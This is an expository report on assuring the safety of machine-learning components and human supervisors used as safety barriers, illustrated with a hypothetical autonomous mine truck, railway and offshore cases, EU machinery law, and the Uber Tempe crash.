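Test data is hard to keep separate from training data because a camera that takes ten pictures a second produces long runs of near-identical ones. If the mine shuffles the pictures and sets aside every fifth one for testing, almost every test picture will closely match one in the training data, and the detector can do well by memorizing. It is safer to set aside whole days of pictures, with people who do not appear in the training data.

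The results should come out separately for each condition, because a single average can hide a serious weakness. The figures below are invented.

| Condition | Share of encounters with people | Chance of missing the person | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Dusk or night | 15% | 1% | 0.15% |
| Heavy dust | 10% | 5% | 0.50% |
| Rain | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| All encounters | 100% | | 0.77% |

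Dust accounts for a tenth of the encounters and about two thirds of the misses. The same network would have a miss rate of 0.1 per cent on pictures from clear days and 1.8 per cent on a test set with equal numbers of pictures from each condition. Neither figure is the rate at which the detector will miss people on the mine's own roads.

Even the 0.77 per cent figure may be wrong for a barrier, because the mine needs the braking function only when the learned controller has failed, which may happen mostly in dust. Suppose 80 per cent of demands come in heavy dust, 10 per cent at dusk or night, and 5 per cent each on clear days and in rain. The detector would then miss about 4.2 per cent of the people it is meant to protect, which moves it from the range for safety integrity level 2 to the range for level 1. This calculation does not address how many test encounters are needed to support such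 percentages.

### A reliability model for learned classifiers

*Reliability assessment and safety arguments for machine learning* develops the same weighted sum into a general method. The model divides the possible inputs into many small cells and estimates two things for each: the share of real inputs that fall in it (p) and the chance that the network gets such an input wrong (λ). The chance of an error on the next input is then

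λ = p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + p₃λ₃ + …

Each cell must be small enough that all its inputs have the same right answer. This seems possible for images, since images of different things lie well apart in standard datasets. Using such small cells also gives local robustness a clear role in the argument, because testing small random changes around an image is a way to estimate λ for its cell.

The researchers first tried the method on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The network got 1.8 per cent of ordinary test points wrong. The plain average over all cells was 0.30 per cent. The weighted figure was worse, at 0.49 per cent, because the errors lay near the middle of the square, where most of the points fell.

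Pictures have too many dimensions for a grid, so the researchers used another network to compress each picture to a handful of numbers, estimated how common each kind of picture was, and then tested a random sample of cells. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the estimated error rate was 32 per cent for an ordinary network and 9.7 per cent for one trained on deliberately altered pictures (adversarial training). The ordinary network did better on unaltered test pictures, with 8.5 per cent errors compared with 16.3 per cent. A mine operator who chose by the usual test score alone would have picked the network with the worse estimated reliability.

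The researchers also tried the model on two vehicles. One was a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and its own docking cage. Adversarial training lowered its average precision from 0.92 to 0.85 (1 is perfect) but improved its estimated reliability. The other was a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Its average precision dropped from 0.99 to 0.80, and its score for one-way signs fell to 0.52. The researchers warn that such a large loss of accuracy can cancel the benefit of greater robustness.

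A comparison in the paper's appendix shows that statistical estimates and formal verification can give very different results. For one handwritten digit, the model's estimate of the chance of an error within the cell was less than one in 10¹⁸, but a formal tool could not verify the same cell.

The model rests on strong assumptions, and the most doubtful one for a mine is that the collected data represent real operation. In the version for images, the sampled cells all lie around images already in the collection. If the collection contains nobody in a rain cape, people in rain capes have no effect on the result. The published arguments also cover only classification. They leave out where the object is, whether the network keeps track of it and how soon the network detects it, although a braking function that recognises a person half a second late may be useless.

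To determine how low λ has to be, the paper derives targets from a hazard analysis and a fault tree, and suggests using human performance as the benchmark for the whole system. For underwater inspection, that would mean the performance of divers and remote operators, but there may be too few records of how often they make mistakes.

### The driverless regional train

A driverless train needs another way to detect obstacles on the track, and Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), two Siemens engineers, state in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that traditional automation alone can't do this. They describe how the German project safe.trAIn built and assessed an example safety case for a learned obstacle detector. The safety case covered only certain functions.

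The team's argument starts from a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", such as inaccurate labels, lack of robustness and a poorly specified operating domain. They break each concern down for the particular train. Fog, for example, matters a great deal to a regional train but hardly at all to a vehicle inside a factory. They then write a verifiable requirement for each part, with a threshold if possible, and assign a method of producing evidence to a stage of development. Setting the thresholds takes expert judgement, because often nobody can work out how much a given weakness in the network affects the train's safety.

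The project found suitable methods for most of the list. Software could produce much of the evidence automatically each time the team trained a new version. For concerns about real operating data, Zeller and Schnitzer suggest using test tracks or running the detector in shadow mode during normal service. The mine could do the same on trucks that still have drivers.

For four concerns, the project could not show that it had dealt with the problem:

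- **Synthetic pictures.** Nobody had sufficiently demonstrated that the gap between artificial and real pictures was harmless.
- **Rare cases.** The project lacked a method for finding the unusual situations within the operating domain, and a reliable way to detect situations absent from training.
- **Uncertainty.** The project did not address how to limit the network's uncertainty and monitor it in operation.
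- **Drift in the data.** Methods for detecting it exist, but the project had not applied them to the train.

These gaps are a problem because the barrier is meant for rare cases. Real pictures of people in front of a moving train are scarce and risky to stage, so a developer is likely to rely on synthetic ones. The strongest evidence in the safety case therefore concerns ordinary conditions, where the barrier is least needed.

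A long safety argument is not necessarily complete. Zeller and Schnitzer point to an earlier safety case, built with York's AMLAS method for assuring machine learning, for a pedestrian emergency-braking system. Although the system had a very restricted operating domain, the argument was huge, and it was still unclear whether it was complete.

### Functional-safety standards

When Zeller and Schnitzer reviewed the established standards in 2025, neither IEC 61508 nor the railway standard EN 50126 yet addressed how to develop or assure a machine-learning model. EN 50716, the 2023 railway software standard, describes the challenges of AI in an annex, but only in general terms.

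ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gave carmakers more specific guidance. It describes how to develop an assurance argument in four phases: choosing the AI approach and system design, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verifying and validating the result. It does not specify the safety requirements for the AI.

A mine therefore could not obtain a safety integrity level for a trained detector by following these documents. It could apply IEC 61508 to the sensor, the computer hardware and the brake valve, but it would need its own argument to persuade an assessor about the network.

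### Should a barrier contain a learned part?

The argument against a learned barrier is that it brings back the difficulty the barrier was meant to avoid. The barrier's network and the controller's may also fail together. If both were trained on images of the same pit in the same dry summer, both may miss the first person to appear in a rain cape, even if they use separate cameras and computers.

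Instead of relying on a learned component, a mine can also fence people out of the haulage area, or put a radio tag in every helmet and have the truck brake when a tag comes close. The tag system fails when a battery dies or a visitor borrows a helmet without a tag, but an engineer can list those failures, test for them and estimate their rates. Where such measures are practical, they make the safety case much shorter.

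A railway can't fence every kilometre of a regional line or put tags on trespassers and fallen trees. At present the train driver watches for them, but a driver is an imperfect detector too. If the railway removes the driver and the rules forbid a learned detector, nothing on the train will detect a person on the track. In that case, it makes more sense to compare the learned detector with the driver than with an ideal sensor.

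The mine could also treat the learned detector like the laser scanner, as an addition to the distance sensor that can trigger stops but never cancel them. Suppose the sensor misses 20 per cent of people at the roadside and the detector misses 4.2 per cent. Even if the sensor also missed everyone the detector missed, the pair would miss no more than 4.2 per cent. If the evidence for the detector proved worthless, the pair would still miss no more than 20 per cent. In a cautious safety case, the mine would claim only the 20 per cent figure until the detector had built up a record.

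Extra stops have drawbacks, though. At ten pictures a second, a detector that wrongly reports a person once in a million pictures stops each truck about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 30 trucks would make roughly one needless stop an hour, sometimes with another loaded truck close behind. The mine can reduce these stops by making the detector less sensitive, but the detector will then miss more people.

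## What can product inspection and testing establish?

Once the braking function is installed on a real truck, with or without a learned detector, somebody has to decide whether the truck may drive. By then the mine will have certificates, test reports and signed forms. These documents come from four different activities, although people often call all of them "inspection" or "certification". The same braking function can do well in one activity and badly in another.

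### Four kinds of check

Component inspection compares one physical item with its specification. For example, a technician checks a brake valve's part number and times how long it takes to open. If the specification allows 0.2 seconds and the valve takes 0.35, the technician returns it to the supplier. The inspection does not establish whether 0.2 seconds is fast enough for a loaded truck.

In type approval, an outside body studies a design's drawings and calculations, usually tests a specimen, and approves the design. The manufacturer then declares that every unit it builds matches the approved design.

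In acceptance tests, engineers connect the sensor, computer and valve and check whether the assembled system stops the truck. They run some tests on the mine's ramps and others on a bench, with the real braking computer connected to a simulator of the rest of the truck.

Finally, a reviewer can read the safety case and judge whether the evidence supports the claims. For each claim, *Assessing a Safety Case*, a guide to scoring such evidence, distinguishes whether the company has specified a process from whether it can show that it applied the process. The mine might have a good written procedure for cleaning distance sensors but no record that anyone has followed it.

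| Activity | Would find in the braking function | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Component inspection | A valve that opens too slowly | A specification that is too weak |
| Type approval | A stopping-distance formula that ignores wet roads | A badly aligned sensor on one truck |
| Acceptance test | Swapped wires, or an extra half-second of delay once everything is connected | Conditions and faults that nobody included in the tests |
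| Safety-case review | No argument about trucks that stop just beyond a blind bend | A wrong measurement in a tidy test record |

A mine that buys a type-approved sensor still has to test the truck it installs the sensor on. The independent verifier in Britain's offshore scheme does parts of several of these jobs, which may be one reason people confuse them.

### Checking which software is on the truck

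Software has no physical dimensions to measure, so inspecting it mostly means checking that it is the approved version. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a formula that uses every byte of a file to produce a number of fixed length, such as 256 binary digits. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half of those digits. If the number calculated from the truck's software matches the one on the approval certificate, the software is almost certainly identical to the approved version.

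A version label is weaker evidence than a hash, because someone can change a file and leave "version 4.2" on it. The hash has to cover everything that affects braking, including the settings and the weights of any learned detector. Suppose the mine hashes only the program, and a technician changes the assumed braking from 3 to 4 m/s². The hash still matches. At 12 m/s, the computer calculates a stopping distance of 24 m, but the truck needs 30 m, so it hits the pickup at 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h. Reading the memory with a separate tool is also better than letting the computer report its own hash, since a hacked computer can report the old one.

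The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will make some of this compulsory. A machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely, show that information at any time in an accessible form, and collect evidence when someone changes the software or its configuration. A log must also record the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale and cover the five years after each upload. According to IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, the European standard that will explain how to meet the tampering requirements has reached its final draft.

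If the mine tested version 4.2, a matching hash shows that a truck has that same version, so the test results apply to its software. The results may still be bad or come from the wrong tests. If version 4.2 contains a programming mistake, every truck with that version has the same mistake. Identical software can also behave differently on a heavier truck or with a sensor mounted 30 cm higher.

### How many successful stops are enough?

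Suppose the braking function fails on a share *p* of demands. The chance that it gets through *n* demands without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A stop function that fails with probability 0.01 on each use has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 trials in a row. A mine that ran 100 successful trials would therefore have rather poor evidence that the true failure probability is below 0.01.

By convention, engineers ask for a run so long that a function at the limit would complete it no more than 5 per cent of the time:

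(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01 this gives 2.9957 / 0.01005 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299. As a shortcut, n is about 3/p. The last column assumes that each test-track trial takes 15 minutes and the crew works eight hours a day.

| Failure probability to rule out | Demands without a failure | Working days on the track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or more | 299 | 9 |
| 0.001 or more | 2,995 | 94 |
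| 0.0001 or more | 29,956 | 936 |

The mine can't wait for real demands instead. If the learned controller on each of 30 trucks misses an obstacle once in ten years, the fleet produces three demands a year and would take about a century to reach 299.

"95 per cent confidence" means that a function at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that p is below 0.01. The one-in-twenty limit no longer holds if the mine keeps repeating the test. A function exactly at the limit has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten separate campaigns, so the mine has to count the failed campaigns too. The mine can also decide in advance to tolerate one failure, but it then needs 473 demands instead of 299.

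The test often rejects equipment that meets the claim. A function that fails on 0.5 per cent of demands, half the rate the claim allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 demands without a failure. At 0.1 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent. To be fairly sure of passing, a mine needs a braking function that fails about one-tenth as often as the claim allows.

#### What the arithmetic assumes

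The formula treats the demands as independent. Suppose the mine runs 300 stops over 30 days, ten a day, and each day's dust and light decide whether all ten succeed or all ten fail. The mine then has only 30 independent results. Thirty results without a failure rule out only failure probabilities of 0.095 or more, a limit almost ten times higher than 300 independent results would give.

The demands must also be representative. If the mine chooses test conditions to match ordinary driving, about 30 of the 299 trials might take place in heavy dust. But 80 per cent of real demands may come in dust, as in the detector example. Thirty trials in dust without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 9.5 per cent in dust, and failures at that rate would affect 7.6 per cent of all real demands. The mine should run about 239 of its 299 trials in dust to match the real share, which would make the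 test much more informative.

The third assumption is that the system stays the same. Each trial is evidence about only one combination of software, settings and equipment, so strictly speaking the count of trials restarts at zero with each new version.

Hidden faults in valves and connectors build up over months. A valve that works once will almost certainly work again fifteen minutes later, so 299 stops in nine days provide little evidence about rust. Those trials are evidence about the program and the design, not the hardware. With tests every six months, the hardware had an average probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0057. To keep the PFD of the whole braking function below 0.01, the program and design may contribute at most 0.0043, and supporting that figure takes 696 demands without a failure.

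### Simulation and fault injection

A simulator makes the larger numbers of tests practical. On the bench, it sends the braking computer the electrical signals that the sensors would produce on a truck travelling at 12 m/s, say 34 m from a pickup. The computer determines whether to brake and sends its signal towards the valve. The simulator then calculates how much the truck would have slowed a few milliseconds later and sends new readings, repeating the cycle until the simulated truck has stopped or hit something. A stop takes four and a half seconds. At ten seconds per run, the bench could complete 29,956 stops in about 83 hours.

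Because the braking computer is the real one, the engineers can catch problems that a simulation running entirely on an office computer would miss, such as a late command when the processor is busy. The test does not include the real distance sensor, though. The simulator supplies the sensor's signals, which are clean unless someone has programmed in the effects of dust.

Suppose all 29,956 simulated stops succeed. The mine can claim a failure probability below 0.0001 for *simulated* demands. If the simulator gets something important wrong, such as how mud builds up on the brakes, in 2 per cent of real demands, the function might fail on every one of those. The real failure probability could then be just over 0.02, about 200 times the claim. This is plausible because the heavy truck whose acceleration differed from its commands by up to 4 m/s² had also worked in simulation.

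The mine can check the simulator by recreating real stops in it and comparing the results, but the number of real stops limits what this can show. If 299 randomly chosen real stops all match, the mine can say with 95 per cent confidence that the simulator is wrong about fewer than 1 per cent of such stops. Running the simulator for another month won't improve that figure. To support a failure probability as low as 0.0001, the mine needs a separate reason to think that the simulator's errors rarely hide a failure. For example, it could give the simulated truck weaker brakes and a wetter road than the real truck will ever have.

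Fault injection, which the mine has already used to look for hidden connections between the controller and the brakes, can shorten the arithmetic too. Suppose mud blocks the distance sensor on no more than 1 demand in 100. In 299 ordinary trials, the crew would see about three blockages. If the engineers instead block the sensor on purpose 299 times, and the truck stops every time, then a blockage defeats the braking function less than 1 per cent of the time. Failures from this cause are therefore below

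0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of all demands. Ordinary trials would have needed 29,956 demands to support that.

The saving depends on two things the mine must show separately. The first is the figure of 1 in 100. If that also comes with 95 per cent confidence, the confidence in the result may be as low as 90 per cent. The second is that the artificial fault behaves like the real one. Tape over a sensor produces no signal, which the self-check can easily detect, but a film of fine dust may produce a weak, plausible signal that the self-check may accept. Even perfect results would cover only the faults on the engineers' list.

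### Learned barriers under the EU Machinery Regulation

Makers of most machines sold in the EU assess their own designs and then apply the CE mark. The EU's Machinery Regulation makes a few exceptions, two of which concern machine learning. One is for separately sold safety components that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The other is for similar systems built into a machine, where the assessment covers only the learned system.

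For both, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent assessor authorised by a government. The manufacturer can have the body examine the type and then build every unit to match, run a full quality-assurance system under the body's supervision, or have the body verify each unit. The criteria for putting products on this list include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risk of a new technology. Learned detectors plausibly meet both of these criteria.

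A haul truck that stays off public roads would probably fall under the regulation. Its person detector ensures a safety function, so it may need third-party assessment. The network that steers the truck can make dangerous mistakes, but it does not carry out a protective measure, so the special assessment applies to the learned barrier and not to the learned controller. General requirements still apply to the controller. For instance, a self-evolving control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.

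The regulation does not cover many of the other machines that need such barriers. It excludes seagoing vessels, mobile offshore units and the machinery installed on them. It also excludes aircraft, trains and ordinary road vehicles, apart from some machinery mounted on them.

#### Does a frozen model "evolve"?

Most learned detectors stop learning before they are sold. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and people disagree about whether the term covers these frozen models.

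The wording of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) suggests that its provisions on learning don't cover a detector with fixed weights, which will give the same answer to the same picture next year. The preamble describes machinery that can learn to perform new actions, and says manufacturers should consider risks from an intended evolution of behaviour during the product's life. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) treats the regulation's language as being about "self-learning" but doesn't settle whether it covers a frozen model. DGUV Test, the testing organisation of Germany's accident insurers, makes the same technical distinction between systems that stop learning and then always behave the same way, and systems that keep learning in use.

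The certification company Intertek (2025) takes the broader view. It argues that the unpredictability comes from how a model acquired its behaviour, whenever that happened, and that a network trained in advance and then frozen would generally fall into the special category. Intertek sells such assessments, so it has an interest in the answer, but there is a good practical argument for its view. The regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules, including during a learning phase, if they could create a hazard. A safety component that kept modifying itself in service would have great trouble meeting that requirement, so the special category might be almost empty if it covered only such components.

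How much the answer matters depends on who sells the detector. Devices for detecting people are also on a second, less strict list, where a manufacturer may assess its own product only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. There is little sign of such standards for learned detectors, so a separately sold one would probably need a notified body on either reading. But on the narrow reading, a truck maker that builds its own detector into the truck could apparently assess the detector itself, because the second list covers products and the built-in detector isn't one.

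Manufacturers' associations argued in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) that differing interpretations would distort the market, and asked to postpone the AI assessments until at least 24 months after official guidance had settled what the provisions mean. A later version from the machine-tool industry, CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), no longer has AI in its title. The trade union confederation ETUC opposed any delay, saying that the text is already clear and that nobody knows when the guidance will be ready.

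ETUC was right to worry about the timetable. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) recorded a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions among the experts drafting the guide. By 11 November, four other chapters had been approved but the AI chapter had not, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Even when finished, the guide won't be binding, as officials confirmed according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

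The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. A manufacturer selling a frozen detector would be wise to book a notified body, because if it wrongly assumed that it didn't need one, it could not legally sell the product.

#### The July 2026 amendment

Machinery containing AI also came under the EU's general AI Act, and in July 2026 lawmakers tried to remove the overlap. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) exempts machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add equivalent health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and monitoring after sale, and apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note from KAN, the German commission that represents safety interests in standards work, describes the change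 as a late proposal that remained contentious for a long time.

EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the Machinery Regulation becomes the main technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. But third-party assessment may start about 18 months before the detailed AI requirements arrive. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act, where these exist.

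#### What a notified body can go on

According to ETUC, an assessor can qualify without harmonised standards. The authorities review its procedures against the state of the art, check that its staff are competent, and have it demonstrate its methods on test models. A certificate would therefore show that qualified outsiders had examined the detector, but not that they had a generally accepted test for it. In *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, written for the German accident insurers, Beckers (2025) concludes that it is currently difficult to demonstrate rigorously that AI is safe, because requirements are missing and the tests are very complex. He recommends starting with assistance functions that get no formal credit for reducing risk. The mine does much the same if it lets the detector trigger extra stops but claims credit only for the distance sensor's performance.

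IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that extends IEC 61508 to AI, helps assessors decide how much evidence to ask for. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) applies it. The report classifies AI by its role and by whether existing standards are enough. A network that makes automatic decisions within a safety function gets the closest attention, and one outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly gets less. On the truck, those would be the person detector and the steering network, respectively. Existing methods are usually enough for rule-based systems, while learned perception typically needs additional ones. Barker and colleagues would add the results to a safety case, not use them in place of one.

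### The outside review of Aurora's safety case

Aurora runs driverless freight trucks on American highways, where no notified body has to approve them. In early 2026, it hired the engineering company Edge Case to review its safety case. Over three months, Edge Case examined the structure of the entire argument and then a sample of claims that it chose itself, with broad access to Aurora's systems and staff. It compared the claims with safety elements from the US road safety regulator and with standards including UL 4600, which covers safety cases for autonomous products, and ISO 26262, which covers electronics in road vehicles.

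Edge Case found the safety case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained", and reported that evidence supported Aurora's claims. Its announcement does not give the number of claims it sampled, how it chose them, or any weaknesses it found. According to Aurora, senior leaders on its internal Safety Review Board discuss open findings every quarter and can reject a safety case.

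The sample size matters. Suppose a safety case has 1,000 claims and one of them, about braking on a wet downhill stretch, lacks proper support. A reviewer who picks 100 claims at random has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. A reviewer who knows which situations are dangerous for trucks would be more likely to find it, and Edge Case may well have chosen claims that way. Without details of the sample, an outsider can reasonably conclude that the argument is well organised and that a widespread lack of evidence is unlikely. The review is much weaker evidence that every important claim is right, and it did not include testing the trucks.

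The two companies are also connected through Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, who sits on Edge Case's board of directors. Edge Case disclosed this in its announcement and said that he does not select projects or influence reports. Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case* repeated the disclosure, but readers still have to take that statement on trust. The Machinery Regulation is stricter with notified bodies. Their top-level management may not include the manufacturer of a product they assess or its representative, and their managers' pay may not depend on the results. If a board seat counts as top-level management, Edge Case could not have done this review as a notified body.

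Before Aurora commissioned its review, the robotaxi company Waymo (2025) had the German testing organisation TÜV SÜD audit its safety case and remote assistance programmes. An audit of a programme mainly provides evidence about how a company produces and maintains its safety cases. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) calls systematic approaches to judging the cases themselves underdeveloped. It proposes comparing a company's argument with safety cases that other experts have already reviewed, then rating the quality of the evidence separately. If such ratings were published with the sample and the open findings, outsiders could see which of Aurora's claims had strong support.

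## Can a human operator count as a barrier?

Engineers can compare the mine truck's software with an approved version, but they cannot check the control room supervisor, the truck's second barrier, in the same way. The supervisor may have slept badly or be busy with another truck. Regulators still accept people as barrier elements, so the mine has to work out what evidence would justify relying on the supervisor.

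Bunn, Dunford and Marshall (2025), three inspectors at the British regulator HSE, argue in *Understanding and managing the non-technical elements of the major accident barrier model* that a human element without a performance standard may in practice be only a safeguard, which is useful but less credible as a barrier. They take the contents of a good standard from guidance by the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors. For the truck, the mine would write down the threat and the goal, who notices, decides and acts, and what competence each of them needs. It would also set the time allowed, the limits of acceptable performance, and how the control room must operate for the barrier to work. Most offshore companies that HSE inspected had no instructions for writing such a standard for a task. Norwegian inspection reports showed similar gaps, even though Norway's regulations name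 the human elements explicitly.

The mine should start with the time allowed, because skill is no use if the truck arrives before the stop command.

### A time budget for the supervisor

Suppose a truck takes the wrong haul road at 12 m/s, and a crew is repairing a drain 250 m beyond the junction. Software in the control room compares the truck's reported position with its planned route and sounds an alarm. The times below are invented.

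| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The position report arrives and sets off the alarm | 2 s | 24 m |
| Noticing: the supervisor turns to the alarm | 2 s | 24 m |
| Understanding: finds the truck on the map and sees where it is heading | 4 s | 48 m |
| Deciding: chooses to stop it | 2 s | 24 m |
| Acting: presses that truck's stop button | 1 s | 12 m |
| The command reaches the truck and the brakes take hold | 1 s | 12 m |
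| The truck brakes to a standstill at 3 m/s² | 4 s | 24 m |
| Total | 16 s | 168 m |

The truck stops 82 m short of the crew, with 6.8 seconds to spare. The supervisor's part takes 9 seconds, just within the mine's 10-second limit. Communication delay counts twice, once for the position report and once for the command. If the mine moved its control room to a distant city and the link added 2 seconds each way, only 2.8 seconds would remain.

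The budget also assumes that the supervisor is free when the alarm sounds. Suppose each truck raises four routine alarms an hour, each takes 30 seconds to deal with, and the supervisor finishes one before starting the next. With ten trucks, routine alarms take up 20 minutes of every hour, so there is a one-in-three chance that the supervisor is busy when the wrong-road alarm sounds. In 77 per cent of those cases, the current task has more than 6.8 seconds left to run. The supervisor would therefore be too late on at least

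1/3 × 0.77 ≈ 26 per cent

of demands, without making a single mistake. With five trucks, the figure is about 13 per cent. The mine could give the wrong-road alarm its own sound and tell supervisors to drop everything when they hear it, but then it has to consider what happens to the truck they were helping.

A training certificate contains none of these figures. It can show that the supervisor knows what the alarm means and which button to press, but not that they will respond within 10 seconds while watching ten trucks. Training also doesn't shorten the radio delay or the braking distance.

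### How quickly do people respond?

Some specialists would consider 9 seconds far too short. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, suggest that an operator typically needs 2 to 10 minutes to handle an unexpected situation. The 10-minute figure comes from EEMUA 191, an alarm guideline under which an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour. The 2-minute figure comes from US Airways Flight 1549, which lost all engine power after hitting a flock of birds. Its very experienced pilots took about that long to decide what to do before they landed on the Hudson River. Johnsen and Park regard 2 minutes as an exceptional minimum.

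This evidence is weaker than it looks. A limit of six alarms an hour is a workload guideline, not a measurement of response time, and the Hudson landing is a single case. Johnsen and Park also describe people who have to work out what is happening. A supervisor who hears a familiar alarm with only one correct response may need only seconds, if they trust the alarm enough to press the button without investigating. If nine in ten wrong-road alarms are false, supervisors will investigate first, and responses at the mine will again take minutes.

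Experiments on drivers give some idea of how long a person needs to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 people in a simulated self-driving car at 70 mph, which occasionally asked them to take over when there was no emergency. The median driver needed about 4.6 seconds when doing nothing else and 6.1 seconds when reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. At 12 m/s, the mine truck covers 312 m in 26 seconds, so a time budget based on the median would be far too short for the slowest person. These drivers also had an easier task than the supervisor, because they were responding to a direct request and did not have to identify a danger.

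Noticing something without a prompt is harder. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular jumps and asked them to press a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened twelve times each half-hour. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour of a two-hour session. Trucks take the wrong road far less often than the pointer made a double jump. A control room is more varied than a blank dial, so the percentages won't transfer, but the decline is a good reason not to rely on a supervisor to spot trouble on a quiet screen.

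Research on remote operation is more encouraging. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways for a remote operator to guide automated vehicles past road works, varying how many vehicles requested help at once. It concludes that an operator can handle several simultaneous requests within certain limits, and participants were more satisfied with two requests than with one. But the results apply to "alert and refreshed" operators and to vehicles that detected their own need for help, so they don't cover a learned controller that has missed a pickup and therefore sends no request.

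### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, but this was off while Uber's system was driving. The last barrier was therefore the operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

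The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and it kept changing its prediction of where she would go. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, to avoid braking for false alarms, so it warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had been looking down at a phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

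The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. There was probably enough time to decide and act, then, but the operator had to see the hazard unaided because the alarm came too late to help. The operator had completed Uber's training, which is another reason to doubt certificates. The Board also criticised Uber, which had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier and rarely reviewed the recordings that would have shown what its operators were doing. A mine that counts its supervisor as a barrier should therefore have some way to check whether the supervisor is watching.

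### Companies that rely too much on monitoring

Norway's regulator, Havtil, has found the same assumption in the oil industry. According to its *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* (2025), many companies rely on a constant human presence to monitor an AI system and step in if it fails. Elisabeth Lootz, a principal engineer at Havtil, objects that people have a limited ability to monitor automated systems without losing track of the situation, and become less able to intervene over time. She adds that many digital projects fail to deal with people's tendency to trust automation too much.

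The finding comes from audits, meetings and studies since 2018, which Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025) describe in more detail. Many managers and experts told them that the systems would be safe because there would always be "humans in the loop". The companies sometimes consulted users late, or mainly about normal operation, and made little use of specialists in human performance. Developers tended to assess one person working with one system, although a driller's cabin or control room contains several people and many systems. Lootz and colleagues also saw little planning for the training and exercises users would need.

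There is no count of companies, so it is hard to say how common each weakness is, and some developers did have a strong grasp of major accidents. The finding also can't be checked against accident statistics. Havtil had received no reports of AI-related incidents, but the industry had no criteria for reporting them.

### A safe state that gives people time

If the supervisor needs more time, the mine can design the truck to provide it. Drilling researchers at NORCE have developed this idea as safe mode management. When the automation can't continue, it puts the rig into a temporary safe state instead of shutting down abruptly or handing everything to the driller at once. The driller then has time to understand the situation before taking over.

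*Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* (2021), an earlier NORCE paper, explains how this works. One software module tracks what the rig is doing, and a second chooses a response. For example, if the drill string meets too much resistance on the way up, the system first lowers it, then moves it up and down while pumping and rotating to clear any debris. If the string still does not move smoothly, the system goes into a safe mode and leaves the problem to the driller. Switching everything off instead could make matters worse, because drilling fluid thickens when the pumps stop, and restarting them carelessly can cause a pressure surge that fractures the rock.

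The paper assumes that the driller's awareness is low while the automation is in control, which is much safer than assuming constant attention. The researchers' tests of their decision-making system on a virtual rig do not show how long real drillers need to recover their understanding, so they cannot establish how long the safe state has to last.

NORCE's 2026 article, summarised by Havtil, uses three "what if" scenarios to explore what the driller must understand. In the first, an autonomous system makes drilling decisions from uncertain data, and the driller cannot see enough of its reasoning to intervene in time. In the second, AI controls the well pressure while an operator supervises, and the operator loses track because the screen does not show the basis for the AI's decisions. In the third, a planning tool based on a language model produces a plan with errors, and people who don't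 understand the model's limitations use the plan. A safe state would help most in the first two scenarios. In the third, people may have accepted the errors before drilling starts, so they need a way to find errors in the plan.

These scenarios are illustrations rather than experiments, but they usefully distinguish having time from having information, both of which the driller needs. The researchers also want systems from different suppliers to flag disagreements automatically, so that the driller does not have to compare screens to find them.

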